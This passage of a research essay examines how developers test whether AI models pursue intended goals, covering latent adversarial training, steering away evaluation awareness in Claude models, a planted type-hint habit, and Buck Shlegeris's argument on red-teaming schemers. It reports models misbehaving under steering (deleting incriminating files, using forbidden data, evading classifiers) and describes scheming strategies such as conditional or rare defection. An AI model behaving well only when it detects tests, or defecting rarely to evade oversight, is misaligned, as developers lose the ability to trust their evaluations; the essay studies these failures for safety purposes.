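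A direct test could start with two groups of agents. One would train with the coin always at the right-hand end, and the other with the coin in random places until its agents reliably sought it. Both groups would then receive the same amount of further training on levels with the coin at the end. Some agents in each group would train normally, some with random perturbations to the hidden state, and some with LAT. A fourth set would train without perturbations but with the coin moved in a few levels. Langosco and colleagues have shown that moving the coin in this way changes the agent's behaviour, so this set would confirm that the test can detect a change of goal.

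CoinRun has no written answers to use as labels. One option is to penalize the agent when a perturbation changes its choice of action:

$$\min_\theta \; -J(\theta) + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_s\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon} D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid f(s))\,\big\|\,\pi(\cdot\mid f(s)+\delta)\big)\Big]$$

Here *J* is the average reward, *s* is a situation in a training level, and π gives the probability of each action. *D*<sub>KL</sub> measures how far the perturbed probabilities are from the normal ones, and λ sets the weight of the penalty. The penalty trains the agent to keep doing whatever it already does. It would make little difference to take labels from an expert that seeks the coin, because the expert also goes right on these levels.

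The final test would use new levels where the coin is reachable but well off the route to the end. The coin should be off the route because even a crude policy collected more than half the coins in Armstrong and colleagues' benchmark. Experimenters would record whether the agent took the coin first, reached the end first or did neither. Abdel Sadek and colleagues similarly measure success at the true goal and the proxy separately, which helps distinguish a wrong goal from poor navigation. The results would be interpreted as follows.

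| Result of LAT, compared with ordinary further training | Interpretation |
|---|---|
| Agents that ran right now take the coin more often and fail no more often | LAT moved their objective towards the intended goal |
| Agents that ran right resist perturbations but still pass the coin | They became robust and kept the wrong goal |
| Agents that sought the coin now run past it to the end | LAT damaged the intended goal |
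| Agents reach neither the coin nor the end more often | LAT damaged their competence, so the result reveals little about goals |

The label problem suggests that the second and third results are most likely. Random perturbations would show whether the adversary's search matters or any disturbance has the same effect. Experimenters would need several agents per condition and a range of radii, scaled to how much each agent's hidden states normally vary. They should also choose the training settings without looking at the final test levels, since developers who don't know the wrong goal couldn't tune on such levels.

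Measuring robustness would require designing a new attack for each trained agent. *Understanding and Diagnosing Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) found that adversarially trained agents were still sensitive to small changes in their observations, but in different places from normally trained agents. Reusing an attack designed for the original agent could therefore make the new one look more robust than it is.

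Another version would apply LAT from the start of training, as Jermyn recommends, while the agent could still learn either goal. Comparing one more training procedure would be feasible, since *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained agents in over 100 ways and tested each in more than 250 unfamiliar environments.

LAT's results could also be compared with those of an adversary that changes the level. Abdel Sadek and colleagues used one that searches for levels with high regret, the gap between the best possible reward and the reward the agent gets. In their cheese maze, an agent that always goes to the corner has no regret when the cheese is there but high regret when it is elsewhere, so the adversary selects more levels of the second kind. With standard training, the cheese had to be elsewhere in about 10% of levels before the agent reliably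 sought it, whereas 1% was enough with this adversary. The reward still depends on reaching the cheese when the level changes, unlike a hidden-state perturbation, where the label is fixed. The method requires a correct reward in the new levels and some way to find or create them.

The maze agent that Mini and colleagues studied may be a better starting point than CoinRun. It reaches the cheese in 71.4% of the mazes where its goals conflict, so LAT could noticeably raise or lower that rate. Experimenters could also repeat the channel replacements after LAT to see whether the agent still uses the cheese's position to choose its route.

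## Tests on released models that suppress the sense of being tested

Moving the coin is enough to show what a CoinRun agent pursues, because the agent can't tell a test level from a training level. A language model, however, often recognizes that someone is probably testing it. This recognition, whether stated or only internal, is called evaluation awareness. A model with good test results may therefore have behaved well because it noticed the test.

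Developers can check this explanation by suppressing whatever in a finished model's hidden state represents "this is a test", then running the test again. Unlike LAT, this involves no training. If the model behaved well only because it recognized the test, it should now behave worse.

The problem became prominent with Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card*, the safety testing report the company published with the model in September 2025. It includes findings from two outside testers. The UK AI Security Institute found that an early version remarked on being in an evaluation 16.6% of the time, compared with 3.5% for Claude Sonnet 4 and 1.6% for Claude Opus 4.1. Apollo Research, a nonprofit that tests models for deception, found no strategic deception in its tests, but the model referred unambiguously to being tested in 58% of cases. Apollo could not rule out that this awareness partly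 explained the low deception rate.

### Finding a direction and subtracting it

Developers can compute a direction for evaluation awareness the way they compute a persona vector, using pairs of prompts that differ only in whether they describe a test. They then subtract a multiple of it from the hidden state while the model runs. Anthropic used single pairs, such as a sentence announcing a fictional scenario and the same sentence announcing a real one. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, averaged over 16 pairs, in which the model reads in one prompt that it is talking to an AI evaluator and in the other that it is talking to a real user.

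Anthropic also looked for directions that had strengthened during training, using a sparse autoencoder to compare an early version of Sonnet 4.5 with the final one. On tests that tempt the model to misbehave, the features that had strengthened most included those for fake or suspicious content, fictional content and machine-generated text. Anthropic tested fourteen directions in all, ten from autoencoder features and four from pairs of prompts.

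Unlike erasing a direction, subtracting a fixed amount along it can overshoot. If a prompt produces a signal of 2 and the experimenter subtracts 5, the result is −3, which may represent stronger confidence that the situation is real than any prompt would produce. Subtracting too little has no effect, and subtracting too much garbles the output, so Anthropic adjusted the strength by hand and used a classifier to discard nonsensical transcripts. The classifier would not catch a slight decline in the model's judgement.

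The experiment needs a control because any change of the same size to the hidden states might cause misaligned actions by disrupting the model's reasoning. Suppose misaligned actions rise from 0% to 8% when the experimenter subtracts a direction associated with being tested. Repeating the experiment with random directions of equal length shows how much of a rise disruption alone causes. Only the increase beyond that can count as an effect of suppressing evaluation awareness.

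Anthropic used ten other features from the sparse autoencoder as its random directions. These are a more demanding control than lists of random numbers because they correspond to patterns in the network's own activity. However, only the features had matched lengths. Anthropic scaled the four prompt-pair vectors by a common factor, which left their lengths unequal, so the control is less exact for them.

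### Claude Sonnet 4.5

The main test used 100 invented scenarios in which the model could act badly for its own benefit, for example by deleting evidence of its misconduct. The table compares it with two other sets of scenarios. The fourth column gives the result for whichever direction had the largest effect.

| Scenarios | Responses that mention a test | Misaligned actions, no steering | Misaligned actions, awareness suppressed | Claude Sonnet 4, no steering |
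|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented temptations | Over 80% | 0% | 8–9% | About 11% |
| Research sabotage | 100% | 0% | A few per cent | Over 40% |
| Financial crimes | 10% | 0% | 0% | — |

Most of the other directions produced rates between 0% and 5% on the first set. The ten random features produced no misaligned actions, though they somewhat reduced talk of testing. If pushing along a random feature caused misalignment 8% of the time, the chance of seeing none in 100 independent prompts would be about one in 4,000. Disruption alone therefore doesn't explain the largest effects.

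Anthropic concludes that Sonnet 4.5's good conduct depends partly on evaluation awareness, but that the model has also improved in other ways, since its misalignment rate under suppression stayed below Sonnet 4's. The research-sabotage scenarios support this better than the first set, where 100 prompts are too few to distinguish 8% from 11%. But Sonnet 4 ran without steering, and a fair comparison would suppress evaluation awareness in both models. Anthropic acknowledges that earlier models may have recognized tests as fictional and played along, in which case evaluation awareness would have raised their misalignment rates.

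An earlier version of Sonnet 4.5 was more sensitive to this suppression. Subtracting almost any of the directions eliminated its talk of testing, and its misalignment rate sometimes rose above Sonnet 4's. Anthropic interprets the smaller effect on the final model as a sign of real improvement. It could also mean that the final model represented the test more strongly or in more ways, so subtracting one direction left more of its awareness of being tested intact. A higher trigger threshold under LAT is ambiguous in the same way.

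In longer audits, where another model improvised each scenario, suppression mostly led Sonnet 4.5 to comply with harmful instructions or go along with leading situations. The model did not start pursuing a hidden aim of its own. In one audit, the unsteered model refused to train on private data marked "do not use". With the "fake or suspicious content" feature suppressed, it used the data while acknowledging that this broke the rules.

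That feature also promotes words such as "fraud", so subtracting it may make the model less suspicious in general. A less suspicious assistant is easier to manipulate into misbehaving, even if its goals are good. Mini and colleagues' edits to the maze agent likewise changed its route without necessarily changing its goals. Anthropic suggests another explanation that doesn't require bad goals, which is that noticing a test reminds the model of its ethical principles.

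Steering a model along a direction can change its behaviour without showing that the direction normally influences it. Anthropic therefore checked whether the four features that had grown in training predicted which of 1,000 unsteered responses from the earlier version were misaligned. Among responses that didn't mention testing, the features predicted misalignment slightly better than chance. Unspoken evaluation awareness therefore seems to have some influence on ordinary behaviour, but these features account for little of the variation.

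### Later Claude models

For Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, Anthropic ran similar tests on deception and sycophancy. Suppressing some directions made the model less forceful with users who believed impossible things, or less likely to reveal that its instructions encouraged deception. But suppressing others made it behave better, and random directions sometimes changed the scores by similar amounts. Anthropic concluded that evaluation awareness was unlikely to have a severe effect on these tests. Without the random directions for comparison, the worse scores could easily have been mistaken for evidence that the model behaved well only when it thought it was being tested.

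Anthropic also checked whether Opus 4.5 was hiding its ability in biology. Anthropic suppressed the model's directions for evaluation awareness and refusal during a test of practical laboratory knowledge and found no significant change in the scores.

The results for Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, were again limited. *Claude Opus 4.6*, by thezvi, quotes the system card as saying that suppression led to "modest increases" in some misaligned behaviour, particularly cooperation with misuse and with harmful instructions from developers. It also notes that steering reduced mentions of testing in the model's output but had less effect on its unspoken awareness. Anthropic raised the possibility that the model recognizes misuse partly by considering whether it is being tested, which would also protect it in real use.

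thezvi remarks that this should not be hard to test. One way would be to suppress the same directions on genuine attempts at misuse taken from ordinary use. If the model normally refused these requests but complied under suppression, the directions would be contributing to its defences outside tests too.

According to longform.social's *Claude Opus 4.7 System Card*, a secondary summary, suppressing the sense of being tested increased deceptive behaviour more in Claude Opus 4.7 than in earlier models, and Anthropic had not fully resolved the finding before release. Fewer than 1% of transcripts in the standard audit mentioned evaluation. If the summary is right, a low rate of such remarks does not show that awareness of being tested has little influence on behaviour.

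For Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic reported "concerning hints" related to evaluation awareness, although the model did better than Opus 4.7 on most alignment measures. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card*, a critique on LessWrong, argues that the card underestimates evaluation awareness, partly because monitoring a model's written reasoning misses anything the model doesn't write down. In June 2026, Anthropic likewise described evaluation awareness in Claude Mythos 5 as significant and not always put into words. For Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic found that the model's internal representations could largely distinguish evaluations from real use, but that the effects on behaviour had so far been modest.

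These results can't be plotted as a trend, because the tests and directions changed from model to model and "modest" could describe quite different numbers. Sonnet 4.5 has the clearest published figures.

Monitoring real use provides a separate check that doesn't depend on a steering vector. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 reports that internal monitoring caught occasional attempts to get around safety classifiers or network restrictions, and rarer attempts to access a service illegitimately, in fewer than 0.01% of completions. These attempts were aimed at finishing the user's task, with no sign of an independent goal. But ordinary work rarely offers the temptations in the invented scenarios, so monitoring provides less evidence about conduct when the stakes are high.

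### Evidence from open-weight models

Heidari and colleagues, at the Quebec research institute Mila, studied what directions for evaluation awareness measure in six open-weight models with 7 to 49 billion parameters. They tested whether each model's direction could distinguish honesty-benchmark prompts from real chatbot conversations. At the best layer in each model, the direction ranked a random benchmark prompt as more test-like than a random conversation over 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The directions therefore carry information about whether a prompt is a test, but they can miss many tests.

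The models rarely mentioned being tested, and a language model judge found no sign of it in at least 93.9% of each model's answers. The models didn't reliably mention a test on the prompts that looked most test-like internally, and in most of the models the direction predicted these remarks no better than a random direction. If a model mentions testing less often after steering, that is therefore weak evidence that it no longer recognizes tests.

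Pushing the hidden state towards the test side changed what some models wrote. On a scale from 0 to 3, the judge's average score rose by up to about 1.5 in an eight-billion-parameter Qwen model, but by only about 0.2 in the larger of two Olmo models. Pushing the other way could lower scores only slightly, because they were already near zero. A larger Qwen model gave empty answers at some combinations of layer and strength. Heidari and colleagues tested the method but did not measure whether suppression made any model behave worse.

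### A model whose behaviour in deployment was known

When Anthropic suppresses evaluation awareness in Claude, nobody knows how Claude would have acted if it had believed the scenario was real. To check whether steering reproduces that behaviour, researchers need a model whose behaviour they already know, both when it believes a scenario is a test and when it believes the scenario is real.

In *Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models to Act Like They Are Deployed* (2025), Hua, Qin, Marks and Nanda trained a language model to add type hints, optional labels in Python code, when it believed it was being evaluated, and to leave them out in deployment. They first trained it on documents describing this habit and a cue that always signalled a test, then reinforced the habit. Steering the model away from evaluation awareness made it write code as it did in deployment, even when the cue was present.

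The steering vector came from the original model, before the training that created the habit, so it could not have worked by encoding type hints. This also resembles a developer's real position, since a developer can look for a general representation of testing without knowing how the model's behavior changes when nobody is testing it.

The type-hint experiment is the strongest evidence that the method can work, but it tested only one planted habit. Type hints are harmless, and the model had no reason to protect the habit or to doubt that a deployment was genuine. A model that was concealing something might need stronger evidence of deployment before it acted differently. The planted backdoors raised the same concern.

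### What good conduct under suppression leaves open

If a model still behaves well when its evaluation awareness is suppressed, and perturbing its hidden states in random directions also has no effect, this is evidence against one rival explanation, that the model behaved well only because it thought it was being tested. This inference assumes that the suppression worked.

The steering direction may capture only part of a model's sense of being tested. A model could recognize a test from its implausible details, its resemblance to published benchmarks and the date, and represent each of these cues differently, so that removing one leaves the others. A model might also detect the steering itself, as some models detect injected concepts, and conclude that someone is running an experiment.

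Steering may also make a model less capable. In the invented scenarios, misconduct usually requires the model to read a set of emails, notice an opportunity and use the right tools. If steering leaves the model unable to do this, its conduct will look better. Experimenters could check for this by giving the steered model harmless tasks of similar length and difficulty. Impairment can also make conduct look worse. When the steered Sonnet 4.5 deleted incriminating files in one scenario, it didn't reason about the deletion as models normally do when they misbehave there. Anthropic suggests that steering may have led it to take every available action without considering the ethics, or may have damaged its reasoning.

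A model trained with LAT might behave well under suppression only because it resists the steering vector, which would make the results harder to interpret. Before drawing conclusions from its good behavior, experimenters would have to show that the vector still changed what the model believed about its situation. They could ask the model whether the scenario was real, but its answers might not match what its hidden state represents.

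Even if suppression is complete and harmless, a model may still have an unintended goal and no occasion to act on it. The CoinRun agent was in this position until the experimenters moved the coin. Similarly, a language model might have a goal that conflicts with its developers' wishes only when it controls a large budget or trains its successor. If no test scenario contains that conflict, the model will behave well whether or not it believes the scenario is real.

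Anthropic's invented scenarios contain conflicts, mostly between honesty and the model's own survival or advantage. They are therefore more informative about those motives than ordinary use is. But they closely resemble scenarios Anthropic had used in training, so the model may partly have learned how to respond to scenarios of that type.

### Why red-teaming rarely clears a model

Behavioural red-teaming means searching hard, before releasing a model, for inputs that make it act badly. In Redwood Research's *Behavioral red-teaming is unlikely to produce clear, strong evidence*, Buck Shlegeris considers scheming models, which are badly misaligned and intentionally try to subvert their developers' safety measures. He thinks red-teaming could reveal that a model is scheming, but is unlikely to show convincingly that one isn't.

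He measures evidence by its Bayes factor, which here is how many times likelier a clean result is from an honest model than from a schemer:

$$\text{Bayes factor}=\frac{P(\text{clean result}\mid\text{not scheming})}{P(\text{clean result}\mid\text{scheming})}$$

Suppose developers want to stop 95% of schemers and wrongly stop only 10% of other models. A clean result must be 18 times as likely for a non-schemer as for a schemer (0.90/0.05), a factor he rounds to 20. If 20% of models were schemers, 1% of all models would be schemers that passed. A test that gives the right answer 90% of the time has a factor of only 9. He expects red-teaming to achieve a factor of about 2.

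One reason is conditional defection. Shlegeris gives a more ordinary example of it than waiting for the factors of RSA-2048. A model working for an AI company might wait to defect until its context is a million tokens long and contains research papers published after its training and plausible results from experiments it ran. Testers would struggle to fake all of this without leaving some sign that it was fake.

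A schemer could also act badly on a tiny, arbitrary share of inputs. Suppose a model will receive a billion inputs in deployment, but testers can test it on only a million. If it defects on average five times per billion inputs, the testers have a 0.5% chance of catching it, but the chance that it defects at least once in deployment is over 99%.

A strong enough search, including one with access to the model's internals, will probably make any model behave badly, because models aren't very robust to adversarial inputs. Developers then can't tell whether they have exposed a schemer or confused an honest model. If they find nothing, they can't be sure they searched well enough. Shlegeris thinks the results of LAT are similarly hard to interpret.

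Suppressing evaluation awareness addresses part of this argument. Developers choose the direction for its meaning, before seeing how it affects the model's behavior, so they are less likely to find a change that would break any model. Comparing the results with those from random directions also provides some of the baseline that Shlegeris says is missing. And suppression could expose a schemer that acts whenever it doesn't suspect a test, even if the test isn't perfectly realistic.

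Suppressing the sense of being tested helps less against a schemer that waits for positive proof of deployment. Removing the thought "this is a test" doesn't supply that proof, such as recent papers or experimental results. Pushing the model towards "this is real" might work, but only if its decision depends on that general belief and not on the specific evidence. Anthropic notes that a model could use rare but strong evidence of deployment as a trigger.

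Suppressing a model's sense of being tested doesn't help against rare, arbitrary defection, which works even if the model can't tell tests from real use. Capability tests provide some reassurance. Anthropic asked models to output a particular word often enough to produce it at least once in deployment, but rarely enough to avoid detection in the 10% of uses that Anthropic would check. Opus 4.5 could do this only for a trivially small number of uses unless it could reason privately first, in which case it succeeded 63.3% of the time with 1,000 uses. Private reasoning therefore makes the strategy more feasible, although real deployments are far larger than 1,000 uses.

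The Bayes factor shows how reliable suppression would have to be. If the test exposes a schemer with probability *q* and an honest model stays clean 90% of the time, the factor is 0.9/(1 − *q*). The last column assumes a 20% probability of scheming before the test.

| Probability of exposing a schemer | Bayes factor | Probability of scheming after a clean result |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 12% |
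| 90% | 9 | 3% |
| 95.5% | 20 | 1% |

No experiment yet supports a value of *q* near 95%. Hua and colleagues' model shows that *q* isn't zero for a simple planted habit. The Claude results can't show the value of *q*, because nobody knows whether any of those models would have behaved differently in deployment. Training could also lower *q*. Shlegeris warns that red-teaming becomes weaker evidence once a model has trained on similar inputs, and suppression tests would presumably become weaker evidence too if developers had trained the model to behave well under suppression.

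Bad behaviour under suppression would be hard to interpret, because it could come from a scheming model, an honest model that no longer suspected fraud, or damaged reasoning. Redwood Research's *To be legible, evidence of misalignment probably has to be behavioral* argues that evidence from a model's internals alone probably couldn't persuade outsiders that the model is misaligned. A steering test does produce behaviour that outsiders can read, but the developers have altered the model, so sceptics could reasonably ask whether the unaltered model would ever do the same.
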